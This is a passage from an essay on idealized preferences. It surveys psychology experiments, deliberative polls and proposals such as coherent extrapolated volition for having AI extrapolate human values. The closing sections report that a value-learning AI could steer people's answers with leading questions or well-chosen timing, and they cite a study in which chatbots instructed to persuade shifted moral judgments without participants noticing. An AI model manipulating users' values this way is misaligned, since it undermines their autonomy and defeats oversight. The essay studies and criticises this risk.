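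A student's own taste need not match an expert's, so this result alone doesn't show that analysis made anyone's judgment worse. Wilson, Schooler and colleagues (1993) used a better standard, the students' own later satisfaction, in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*. Students chose a poster to take home, either a reproduction of a well-known painting or a humorous picture. Over a third of those who had first analyzed their reasons took a humorous one, compared with about one in twenty of the others. Three weeks later, the students who had analyzed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters than the others were.

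Wilson and his colleagues think people analyzing their reasons mention whatever is easy to put into words, then adopt the preference those words suggest. It is easier to say what is good about a joke than about a Monet. A rival explanation is that analysis makes people more critical in general. That would lower their satisfaction with any poster, but it doesn't explain why they chose different ones.

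Both samples were small. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?*, found that giving reasons also made people worse at judging how much others would like advertisements, but better at estimating facts such as the length of the Amazon. The harm therefore seems to depend on the task, and is probably most likely when people know what they like but cannot say why.

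This creates a problem for designing an idealization procedure that the order of cases does not, because an ideal self who has thought carefully about their reasons and one who has lived with the result for three weeks both seem like improvements on the actual person, yet they might choose different posters. Most people would side with the one who has lived with the poster. It is harder to know which to trust about a moral principle, because people can't test a principle as they can a poster, by living with it and seeing whether they tire of it.

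### Whether a small push fades or grows

Most of these participants thought for minutes, while many idealization procedures allow unlimited time. The experiments matter for such procedures only if an irrelevant factor introduced early still affects the outcome after much more thought.

Suppose two otherwise identical people consider the same two cases in different orders and end up one point apart on a seven-point scale. After ten more rounds of thought, they will be less than 0.03 of a point apart if each round shrinks the gap by 30 percent, but 2.6 points apart if each round widens it by 10 percent. Both rates here are invented. The outcome depends heavily on the real rate, which nobody has measured. The toy model of arguments for liberty and equality was similarly sensitive to how fast arguments lose force.

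The effects of irrelevant factors on separate questions might also cancel out. If a person considers a hundred questions and an irrelevant factor moves each answer by one unit in a random direction, the total will typically be about 10 units off, compared with 100 if every answer moves in the same direction. The order in which someone meets moral cases is largely accidental, so its effects may often cancel. The effects of a bias toward what is easy to say would be much less likely to cancel, because it favors the same kind of consideration every time.

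On the other hand, one judgment affects the next. A philosopher who rates two cases alike because of the order in which she saw them may then reject the doctrine of double effect, and use that rejection to judge cases about war or medicine. She may also read people who agree with her. The 2015 study didn't find that order affected views of the doctrine, which weakens the case that she would reject it but doesn't rule it out.

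Preferences between faces returned to normal after two weeks, and the shifts in political opinion shrank within one week. This fading doesn't show that the participants corrected a mistake by thinking about it. They had gone back to their ordinary lives and, as far as anyone knows, were not thinking hard about faces or school policy. They may have forgotten the false answer.

Many of the philosophers had known the trolley problem for years, so their results are the closest thing to evidence about long reflection. The order of cases in a new questionnaire still affected their answers. This doesn't show whether the order in which they *first* met the cases still influences them, but the philosopher Michael Otsuka suspects that it does. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, he suggested that many philosophers approve of diverting a trolley onto a looping track because Judith Jarvis Thomson introduced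 the looping case alongside the ordinary switch case. When he taught students a version of the looping case after a case like pushing, most of those willing to give an opinion disapproved. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published papers and found no strong relationship between the order of the cases and the author's conclusions.

Another reader, Aaron Maltais, proposed telling philosophers about the order effect and letting them reconsider. Schwitzgebel thought this might reduce the effect, or increase it by making them more anxious to be consistent. He added that even if their answers became stable, they might be wrong.

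A good experiment would first push people's judgments apart, for example by randomly assigning them one of two orders. Within each group, it would then randomly assign some people to reflect on the same arguments over several long sessions and the rest to wait for the same length of time. If reflection corrects the initial influence, the gap between the two orders should shrink faster among those who reflect than among those who wait. If reflection compounds it, the gap should grow, or spread to principles and new cases. In a third condition, people could learn about the order effect first. Following participants for several months would show whether any correction lasted.

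Such an experiment would be expensive but feasible. Researchers would need about 330 people in each of the four main groups, or roughly 1,300 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that reflection halves an effect as large as the one on the switch case. They would need to recruit more to allow for dropouts.

Nobody appears to have tested how long an irrelevant influence survives extended reflection. The 2015 study had enough participants and a reflection condition, but gave people only a minute or two to reflect. The two choice-blindness papers from 2025 study whether people notice and report a swap, and the 2026 experiments on revised gambles study how people treat conflicts with an axiom. In 2018, Strandberg and colleagues called for longer follow-ups and for a version in which participants hear further arguments for the opinion they never held, which would provide part of what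 is needed.

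## Predicted and observed change in values outside the laboratory

Participants in laboratory experiments usually reconsider their choices for minutes or hours, but people's values also change over years, and researchers can compare those changes with what people expected. People can grow lazier or more bitter as well as wiser, so a later self is not an ideal self. But if someone misjudges what they will want in ten years, when they will have the same brain and much the same life, they have little reason to be confident about what they would want if they knew everything.

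### Expecting to stay the same

In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, mostly recruited through the website of a French television show. About 80 percent were women. In the study of values, 2,717 people rated how important they found ten values, such as security and success. Some then answered again as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared people's predictions with the memories of people ten years older, such as how much 30-year-olds expected to change by 40 with how much 40-year-olds thought they had changed since 30.

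People predicted less change than the older group remembered. The gap for values was largest among the young but still present among people over 50. For personality, it was about the same at every age. The pattern also appeared in what people would pay for concerts. On average, people offered $129 to see their current favorite band in ten years, while others offered $80 to see their favorite band from ten years ago play the following week.

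The older participants may have exaggerated how much they had changed, and Jarrett (2013), in *“The end of history illusion” illusion*, complained that the study relied on their memories. Quoidbach and colleagues partly answered this by comparing their results with those of another project, which had tested the personalities of 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where 1 means no change, the Americans scored 0.52. The memories in the new study implied a score of 0.51 and the predictions a score of 0.65, so the memories look about right, while the predictions look like underestimates of change. The researchers had no similar data on values, so this check covers only personality.

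Comparing different people also creates a problem, because people may change more in one decade than in another. In 2011, a 40-year-old had just finished their thirties, while a 30-year-old was about to start theirs.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a further objection, reported by the science writer David Berreby. Suppose each of a woman's five favorite things has a 30 percent chance of changing. If someone asks about them one at a time, her best answer is always "the same," although she should expect one or two of them to change. In the study of preferences, people originally answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different." The gap on that scale was only about a third as large as the one the researchers reported after reducing the answers to "same" or "different." Ellenberg's objection applies to values too, because a man who thinks security could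 become either more or less important to him may sensibly leave his rating where it is. To address this, the researchers asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person," and again found that people expected too little change. This answers the objection well for change in general, but the researchers didn't ask the same simple question about values.

The illusion also varies across cultures. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected their values to change less than they remembered them changing, while Chinese participants expected about as much change as they remembered. People may also be partly right to expect less change than they remember. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, young adults thought they had become more open to experience but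 didn't expect this to continue, which fits evidence that openness rises until adolescence and then levels off.

More recent evidence supports the general claim that people underestimate change, at least in personality. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime. The respondents rated personality as changing less than almost any other characteristic. But in data from eight long-running studies of 166,971 people, personality changed about as much as life satisfaction, health and income, and often more. The respondents were judging people in general, so vanity about their own characters can't explain the mistake.

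Someone who knows about this research could assume that they will change more than they expect. They would then be less confident in their present values, but they still wouldn't know which values will change or in what direction.

### Judging future tastes by present ones

People may expect too little change because they use their present tastes to predict their future ones. The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin described this tendency in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003). Let u(c, s) be how much a person values something, c, when they are in state s. A person who is now in state s′ predicts that its value in state s will be

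ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α)·u(c, s) + α·u(c, s′).

The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures the bias. If it is 0, the prediction is correct, and if it is 1, the person assumes that their tastes will not change. Suppose a bag of chips is worth 10 to a man when he is hungry and 2 when he is full, and his α is 0.4. When he is full, he will predict that the chips would be worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 to him when hungry.

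Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen found in *Predicting Hunger* (1998) that office workers in Amsterdam were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack for a week later if they were hungry when they chose. The workers would receive the snack at a time of day when they would probably be either hungry or full. Among those who would probably be hungry, 78 percent chose an unhealthy snack if they were hungry when they chose, and 56 percent did if they had just eaten. Among those who would probably be full, the figures were 42 and 26 percent.

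These workers adjusted in the right direction but not far enough. If predictions about values work the same way, a person's guess about what they would want with more experience will fall between their present view and the correct answer, and they could improve it by adjusting further in the same direction. However, everyone has been hungry many times, whereas someone facing a transformative experience such as parenthood may not know which direction to adjust in. The formula doesn't cover that kind of ignorance.

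### Life with a disability

When healthy people imagine living with an illness or disability, they usually rate that life lower than people who have the condition do. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* cites Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger's interviews with 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54 percent said their quality of life was good or excellent.

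Many researchers think healthy people misjudge what life with a disability would be like. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, they focus on what the disability would change, forget how much of life would stay the same, and underestimate how well people adapt. More information might correct some of these errors. In *Perceptions of the impact of disability and impairment on health*, young able-bodied people rated impairments differently depending on whether the person with the impairment had adapted to it.

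Patients and healthy people may also mean different things by their answers. A patient who rates her health at 7 out of 10 may be comparing herself with other people her age. *Residual Cognitive Capacities* cites research suggesting that such differences can't be the main reason for the gap. But *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the paralyzing disease ALS, argues that patients take a question about quality to be about the good things they still experience, and treat their handicaps as facts of life instead of weighing them against the good. If so, a healthy person who weighs everything together is answering a different question.

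*Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* describes patients who expected their quality of life to improve more than they later said it had. They may have been too hopeful, or they may have raised their standards as they improved.

Even a correct prediction might not settle whose judgment to use. *Adaptation and illness severity* points out that adaptation changes the person while the condition stays the same. Suppose one man loses the use of his legs, takes up painting and comes to love it. Another is in constant pain and gradually stops expecting anything better. Both may say their lives are good. A healthy person could foresee both answers and reasonably give the second less weight, for the same reason the teacher might discount the opinion of the banker she would become.

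NICE, which assesses treatments for Britain's National Health Service, requires valuations of health from the general public. Its stated reason is that a publicly funded service should spend its money in ways relevant to the public. That may be a fair way to divide a budget, but it doesn't show that the public knows what a disability is like.

### A weekend of discussion

Surveys of ordinary life can't show what people would think after considering an issue carefully, because most people never do. The political scientist James Fishkin developed *deliberative polling* to find out. Organizers survey a representative sample of the public, bring its members together to discuss the issues with balanced information, and survey them again. Many people hope deliberation moves participants toward their idealized preferences, the attitudes they would hold with unlimited information and reflection.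 In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues call these "full-consideration" attitudes.

In September 2019, 523 registered American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas at an event called America in One Room. They discussed 47 policy proposals in small groups of about 13 and questioned experts with opposing views. A control group of 844 people only answered the surveys. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, concentrated on the 26 proposals that divided Republicans and Democrats most sharply. Some of the shifts were very large:

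| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to stay | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Keep protections for people brought to the US illegally as children | Republicans | 36% | 61% |
| Give every newborn a government bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

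The parties' average positions moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. The control group hardly changed.

Most of this shift did not last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed both groups again ten months later. Participants had moved considerably back toward their original policy views, and no shift remained relative to the control group.

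Just before the 2020 election, the control group favored Biden over Trump by 3.8 percentage points, while the participants favored him by 28.2, an unexpected difference. Fishkin and colleagues suggest that the weekend made participants more politically engaged, and found that they followed the campaign more closely and were more confident in their opinions. However, their analysis links the change in policy views over the weekend to only about a 2-point increase in the chance of voting for Biden, so most of the difference remains unexplained.

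Changes in opinion lasted better after a later online event about elections and voting, which more than 500 people attended in 2023. Support for restoring the vote to people released from prison rose from 50 to 65 percent and was 58 percent three months later. Support for ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries rose from 44 to 53 percent, then fell to 49 percent. The organizers' summary, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up, reports only policy changes that were still significant after three months, so these figures show that some changes last, but not how many.

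It is not obvious which of a participant's opinions is closer to their idealized preference. Fishkin and colleagues favor the opinion held at the end of the weekend, when people have just heard the arguments. If a Republican went back to wanting fewer refugees because he forgot what he had learned, his opinion at the end of the weekend was probably better informed. But he may also have thought of objections at home that nobody raised in Dallas.

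### When like-minded people talk

Discussion can also push people apart. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 citizens of Colorado to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, talked with one another, and so did people from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Psychologists call this *group polarization*.

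The setting in Dallas was very different. Organizers assigned people to groups at random, so participants met others they disagreed with. The briefing materials gave both sides of every issue, trained moderators made sure groups discussed both, and nobody had to vote in public or reach a joint decision. In a group that already agrees, most of the arguments people hear will favor the same side, and those who want the others' approval may move further in that direction. Sunstein (2000) had already attributed the lack of systematic polarization in Fishkin's groups to their special setting, including the briefing materials.

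Private questionnaires are unlikely to explain the difference on their own. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that even the opinions participants gave anonymously became more extreme and more alike. Groups may not need a mix of views to avoid polarization, either. *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä, 2015) describes moderated discussions of immigration in Finland. People who opposed immigration became more tolerant even when everyone in their group had started out opposed. This suggests that rules and moderation can prevent polarization among people who agree, though it is one study of one issue.

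When someone tries to work out their own idealized preferences, choosing whom to reflect with is part of the procedure. A conservative from Colorado Springs could discuss an issue with her neighbors or with a random sample of Americans, and she might feel after either discussion that she had thought it through. Most people would trust the mixed group more because it supplies arguments she hasn't heard. But organizers still have to decide which arguments to include in a balanced briefing.

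### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

Participants gave up nothing by stating their opinions about refugee policy. Eric Schwitzgebel, who studied order effects among philosophers, tested with Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer whether an ethics class could change what students do (*Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, 2020).

One study assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Both groups read an article, could watch a related video, and had a 50-minute discussion led by a teaching assistant. Afterwards, 43 percent of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the charity group.

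The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52 percent of purchases of at least $4.99 in each group contained meat. Afterwards the figure fell to 45 percent in the meat group and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group. Receipts are better evidence than a questionnaire, because a student buying lunch has less reason to please a researcher.

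In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), 730 students read the philosopher James Rachels's argument for vegetarianism and discussed it. Half also watched a film with footage from factory farms. The share who thought eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37 to 54 percent, and the film did not affect this change. Meat fell from 51 to 42 percent of the larger purchases, while the purchases of students who had not taken the class stayed constant. The film may have strengthened the effect on purchases, but this is hard to tell from the receipts of only 113 students in the class.

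Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante randomly assigned college students to hear a 50-minute talk on how meat contributes to climate change and on the health benefits of eating less of it. In *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years* (2023), they report that the talk reduced students' choice of meat by 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of a return to old habits over three years of follow-up. A short talk can therefore have a lasting effect on behavior, even though the opinions formed over a weekend in Dallas mostly faded. One possible reason is that students choose lunch almost every day and can form a habit, whereas few voters ever act on a view about refugee admissions.

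None of this shows that the students moved toward their idealized preferences. Rachels argues for one side, and an equally good article defending eating meat might have moved them back.

### Reasoning, pressure, information and drift

A person's opinion can change because they reasoned better, wanted to agree with others, learned a fact, or would have given a different answer anyway. Only better reasoning and the desire to agree depend on discussion or reflection, and only better reasoning is clearly what an idealization procedure is supposed to produce.

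People's answers can change considerably even without deliberation, and control groups help separate this drift from the effects of deliberation. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, analyzed two online deliberative polls run with Meta, the larger of which had 6,342 participants and 6,101 controls in 32 countries. They measured how often two people swapped places, so that the one who had supported a proposal more now supported it less. Their results imply that on a typical question in the larger poll, about 38 percent of pairs swapped places after deliberation, compared with about 35 percent in the control group, whose members had only answered the same questions twice. Most of the swapping therefore had nothing to do with deliberation. Disagreement also fell slightly in the control group on nearly every question, so without controls, researchers could easily attribute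 to discussion a consensus that would have appeared anyway.

The effects of information and discussion are harder to separate. Fishkin and colleagues say that when earlier polls gave some people information alone, their opinions changed little or not at all. The talk about meat and climate, however, changed behavior without group debate. Facts may be enough when people already care about the consequences but didn't know about them, as with the man who mistakes petrol for gin.

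Goyal and colleagues looked for signs of reasoning in a third event, which had no control group, by having a language model score 6,232 statements. Groups whose members spoke in favor of a proposal tended to move toward it, and even people who had said nothing about it moved. The link was stronger when speakers justified their positions, but new ideas made no detectable difference. The researchers see this as a sign that people respond to good reasons. But they scored justification by whether a statement included examples or anecdotes, and a vivid anecdote can persuade people even when it isn't a good reason. People might also have moved because they could see which way the group was leaning.

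A better test would randomly assign groups to hear either strong or weak arguments for the same conclusion, with the same facts and the same number of speakers in favor. If both sets of groups changed their views equally, better reasoning would be an unlikely explanation for the change. Organizers could also ask participants on the first day how they expect to answer on the last. If a Republican in Dallas predicted that he would still want fewer refugees, but by Sunday he no longer did, he would have failed to extrapolate his own preferences over a weekend.

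## Proposals to have machines extrapolate human preferences

The main attraction of having an AI extrapolate people's preferences is that it might predict changes in their views that they can't predict themselves. A Republican who arrived in Dallas on Friday might not have guessed what he would think about refugees by Sunday, but a machine that had seen thousands of people respond to the same arguments might have. Nobody can think for a thousand years to find out what they would then want, but a strong enough reasoner could perhaps work out roughly where that thinking would lead.

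The person still has to tell the machine what to work out. Suppose it can accurately forecast what a man would want after reading every relevant book, or after ten years in a monastery, or after a year of skillful flattery. The forecasts don't show which of these procedures he should use or why he should act on the result. Better prediction leaves both questions open, unless the machine can help answer them too.

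### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky made the best-known proposal of this kind in his 2004 essay. He suggested that a superintelligent AI should start by finding out what humanity would want under better conditions, and act on that. He called this humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, and defined it in a series of short phrases:

- *Knew more.* The AI replaces people's false beliefs with true ones, such as Fred's belief about the diamond.
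- *Thought faster.* This also covers thinking better, as people might with more brain cells.
- *Were more the people we wished we were.* The AI allows for changes that people want in their own characters, such as Fred's hope to be free of hatred. This can make the forecast more certain or less. A man who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer, but if he doesn't know what kind of person he wants to be, thousands of his other choices may be uncertain too.
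- *Had grown up farther together.* The AI models how people would influence one another, instead of imagining each of them alone in a padded cell.
- *Converges rather than diverges.* Where people's later wishes depend on decisions they haven't made yet, the AI leaves their options open.
- *Cohere rather than interfere.* The AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Strong, clear wishes count for more, so 10 percent of humanity could block something that 60 percent wanted weakly and confusedly.
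- *Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated.* Before using one of Fred's desires, the AI asks whether Fred would want it to count.
- *Interpreted as we wish that interpreted.* The procedure can revise or replace itself.

To extrapolate one mind, the AI would build a detailed model of it. It would then estimate what would happen if that person gained new knowledge, had a year to think or had fifty years to grow. It would need only the broad results that it could predict with confidence. Yudkowsky wanted to turn the problem into a question of "simple fact," which a machine good at facts could answer.

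Machine extrapolation would greatly help with prediction. But what a person concludes after a year's thought depends on what they read and whom they talk to, and somebody has to choose both. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, concedes that even a term like "know more" seems to depend on values.

### When the AI should hold back

One reason an extrapolation can have an unclear result is *spread*, or unpredictability. For example, someone may have a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on events that are random or too complicated to calculate. The woman whose conclusions about lying depended on which case she considered first would show spread if the AI couldn't tell where she would start.

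*Muddle* is self-contradiction. In Yudkowsky's example, a man won't want a banana if he gets one, but will complain that he wanted one if he doesn't get it. Cheragh is muddled in the same way, because she will regret her choice whether or not she writes her novel.

The result may also be at a great *distance* from the actual person, who would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky imagines that our remote future selves are 80 percent likely to care enormously about cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

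His general rule is that as distance and spread grow, a recommendation to do something should lose weight much faster than a warning not to. He gives no formula, but if each step away from the actual person halved a recommendation's weight and reduced a warning's by a tenth, then after five steps the recommendation would keep about 3 percent of its weight and the warning 59 percent.

This makes sense when ignoring good advice does little harm. It is harder to apply when a person has only two options, because warning against one means recommending the other. Galaxy Joe, a vastly more intelligent version of Carlsmith, warned him that choosing the world of happy puppies would be a ridiculous mistake, but heeding that warning would mean building the incomprehensible machines. Yudkowsky partly deals with this by requiring less agreement to avoid a narrow outcome than to steer the world into one.

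When spread and muddle are too great, the AI must leave the question open rather than guess. It calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down in an orderly way, so that the failure is visible and harmless. This is a sensible precaution against uncertainty, but it would not catch the tough man's contempt for pity. An AI could predict that contempt with confidence, the contempt contains no contradiction, and the man would agree with it as soon as anyone described it to him.

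### A procedure that can replace itself

Yudkowsky would let the procedure itself correct such faults. The programmers write only a first version, meant mainly to find out which procedure people would want. People might prefer a better method of extrapolation or none at all. If they preferred none, the AI would turn itself into something else or shut down. The programmers therefore don't need to be perfect, as long as their first version works well enough to answer this question.

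Yudkowsky acknowledges that different acceptable starting points might lead to different final procedures, each the best by its own standard. He would be content with any of them if it made the world a nice place to live. This is reasonable for someone who wants a good outcome, but it means some of the initial designers' choices may survive every round of correction.

Yudkowsky also suggests a way to choose a starting point that depends less on the programmers' own opinions. He imagines terrorists who are writing a superintelligence and sincerely fear making a mistake, and asks what he would advise them. Telling them to adopt his values would be useless, because they would listen only to advice that he would also accept from them, such as to rely on what they would want if they knew more and had grown up among more people.

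The tough man could similarly ask what procedure he would recommend to a neighbor he considers hopelessly sentimental. The neighbor would ignore "Be less sentimental," so the man would have to suggest something more general, such as finding out how other people's lives turn out. If he then followed his own advice, he might lose some biases he can't see in himself, though he would probably keep any that he and the neighbor share.

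Another safeguard is a *Last Judge*, a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or reject it. But the judge might reject an improvement, just as an American from 1800 would have hated much about the year 2000, including interracial marriage. And if the programmers kept adjusting the procedure until the judge approved, they would be choosing the outcome themselves. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts. According to Arbital, if a project needed a dozen attempts, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws nobody could see.

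Yudkowsky says in the essay that he changed his mind within two days, and he left the older ideas in to show that he was still working on the problem. He had realized that his cautious rules could preserve the programmers' mistakes, because people might never reach the wide agreement needed to replace a poor first version. He therefore made the rules about agreement optional. Arbital's account describes CEV as far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at such an AI, and recommends beginning with a machine that performs a limited task.

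Yudkowsky never claimed that CEV would have authority over anyone's opinions. If it did something he disagreed with, he would feel no obligation to change his mind. He thought the AI should not reveal its reasoning, so that people would go on inventing their own philosophies. Otherwise, someone might ask their extrapolated self what to do and learn that its only method was to ask its own extrapolated self. Carlsmith's ideal self has the same problem, because it only tries to work out what an ideal self would choose. Even without authority over opinions, an AI that follows CEV would reshape the world according to wishes that the actual people need not accept as their own.

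### A parliament of possible selves

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post co-written by crazy88, compares CEV with theories such as Railton's. It adopts the evidential reading, so the AI's forecast can contain small errors as long as it is accurate enough to guide the design of a better AI.

The post also describes a *parliament of selves*, based on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of a person, starting from different ages and following different paths through life. Some of these versions sit in a parliament, where they vote and make trades. A version who cares strongly about one question can give up influence on other questions to win that one.

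According to crazy88, letting a person's possible selves vote avoids three of Sobel's four objections. A woman who loved dancing at twenty and her garden at fifty doesn't need a single advisor, since both selves can vote. Nobody has to live thousands of lives, forget them and then remember them all at once, so the memories can't distort anyone's judgment or drive them insane. The fourth objection remains, because selves who have enjoyed superhuman lives might still conclude that the actual woman would be better off dead.

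The parliament also creates new problems. No member has lived the other members' lives, so a monk may undervalue music, for example. If sixty monks and forty musicians have seats, the monks will probably win, and whoever assigned the seats will have decided the outcome. crazy88 points out that if most of a person's possible lives would drive them mad, choosing members at random could fill the parliament with mad people. The designers might also have moral responsibilities toward such detailed simulations.

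The outcome also depends on the bargaining rules. A 2023 note on Arbital accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to Bostrom's original version, in which a randomly chosen member becomes dictator if the talks fail. Suppose 1 percent of the members would ruin things for everyone else, and the ruin would be 100 times as bad as a good outcome is good. Without a deal, the others can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. They would therefore do better to give up everything in exchange for avoiding ruin.

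In the comments on the post that crazy88 co-wrote, Yudkowsky replied that his main motive was practical. He wanted a definition of what is good for people that a computer could approximate, as a real chess program approximates perfect play. Perfect play is well defined once the programmer has defined a win, whereas telling the programmer that the computer should make good moves doesn't help.

In Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI would model how a man makes decisions, separate his values from his beliefs, replace the beliefs with better ones and run the model again. If he had been about to drink bleach, the corrected model would choose water. Separating values from beliefs is the hard part. Armstrong and Mindermann later proved that no one can distinguish a person's values from their mistakes using behavior alone, and Yudkowsky expected any accurate model of human decisions to be very messy.

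### A person deliberating in a simulation

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define the target more precisely. *Indirect normativity* is Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find its goal instead of stating the goal. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the basic idea as a function, U, that assigns a value to each possible world, w:

U(w) = the value I would give to w after ideal reflection.

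In the 2012 proposal, a simulated person reflects in a favorable setting, with a powerful computer and as much time as they need. They can study, build tools and work out how best to reflect before they answer. The process produces a number, and the AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible. The AI would reason about the likely result without having to run the simulation, which might take impossibly long. A mathematician can similarly know something about a calculation too long to carry out.

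This leaves much of the specification to someone with more time to think about it, although the actual person still has to choose the setting. Christiano did not consider the proposal an adequate way to control AI, but as far as he knew, it was the first precisely stated goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences.

Critics argued that it is hard to show that an ordinary intelligent person, once simulated, would be capable enough to make progress. They also doubted that an AI could predict anything useful about such a long and unfamiliar process. A third objection was that the AI has a motive to influence the simulated person, because it does better if the number is easy to raise. Keeping outside messages out of the simulation would help, but the person might still build an equally powerful AI inside it, or start reasoning about what the AI outside will do.

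Someone who spends thousands of years in a simulation may also stop thinking like any living human. A later version of the proposal therefore relies on real people whom an AI protects while they think. These people either say what they want for their own future or pass the question on to people slightly later in time, so that nobody has to rely on someone whose thinking is unfamiliar to them.

However, the later people have a stake in the answer. If they discover that the AI made a bad choice years before and say so, they are favoring a history in which they might never have existed. Deborah's case was similar, because once she had her child, she would prefer that child to the healthier one she could have had by waiting.

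### Whether language models can predict reflection

Language models make it possible to test the prediction step on a small scale. People care about far more than their behavior shows, so a machine has to infer most of their values from a small sample. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that this is possible because some values rationally give rise to others. For example, if a woman values her independence and believes that debt would threaten it, a machine can infer that she will want to avoid debt, even if she has never had a chance to borrow. This kind of inference works well for predicting what she will value as a means to her ends, but it helps less when those ends conflict.

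Tests with imaginary people have given worse results. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) had five leading models play partisans, such as a Republican, and answer questions before and after reading balanced arguments. Real people become less hostile to the other party in deliberative polls, but the character played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 became more hostile. The same character erred in the opposite direction on questions about its own party. The result shows that a model can imitate Republicans' current views well and still be wrong about how those views would change. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, which may do better.

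Simulated discussions can be misleading too. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), AI agents answered one another with reasoned and varied arguments even when their opinions did not reliably match the population's. Agents may also change position for reasons unrelated to what the others said.

These studies concern typical partisans and whole populations. To help one person extrapolate, a model would have to predict that person's later opinion. Researchers could test this at a deliberative poll by giving a model each participant's answers to the first questionnaire and asking it to predict their answers to the last one.

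The model would have to beat crude rules that already do fairly well. Among Republicans in Dallas, support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent. Predicting that nobody would change sides would have been right for at most 69 percent of them, and predicting that nobody would support the proposal by Sunday would have been right for 66 percent. The test should also include the participants' own forecasts, since the reason for using a machine is that it might predict their views better than they can.

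### Advice that changes the answer

A machine could also make its predictions come true by influencing the person. Armstrong (2015) warned in *Motivated Value Selection* that an AI that learns people's values by asking questions could steer the answers. It could ask leading questions, wait until people were tired, or use whichever trolley case led to the principle it preferred. Philosophers' judgments change with the order in which they see cases, which suggests that steering people's answers might not be difficult.

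*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also suggests that people's moral judgments are easy to shift. In the study, 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to change their judgments and four with a neutral one. The first chatbot made people stricter or more lenient, depending on its instructions. Their judgments shifted by about 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations at first, and by 1.0 to 2.1 two weeks later. The neutral conversations had no effect. Participants did not notice that the first chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing.

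The exact sizes of these shifts are uncertain because only 53 people took part. Still, the shifts grew over two weeks, whereas the false political opinions that Strandberg and colleagues gave people weakened within one week.

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that after reading a model's counterargument, about 32 percent of participants reversed their judgment of the switch case and 37 percent did so for the footbridge case. Because a counterargument opposes whatever the person said first, the same program could lead one person to approve of pushing the man and another to condemn it. Savage's and Allais's arguments likewise persuaded people in both directions.

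An AI can influence people without being told to persuade them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people discussed everyday dilemmas with a language model acting as a thinking partner, and their priorities shifted toward personal concerns. The shift was temporary, but the effects of an important decision made during such a conversation would last longer.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) treats persistence as a sign that people have internalized a view more deeply. That may be right, but a lasting change is not necessarily a better one, because people can internalize mistakes.

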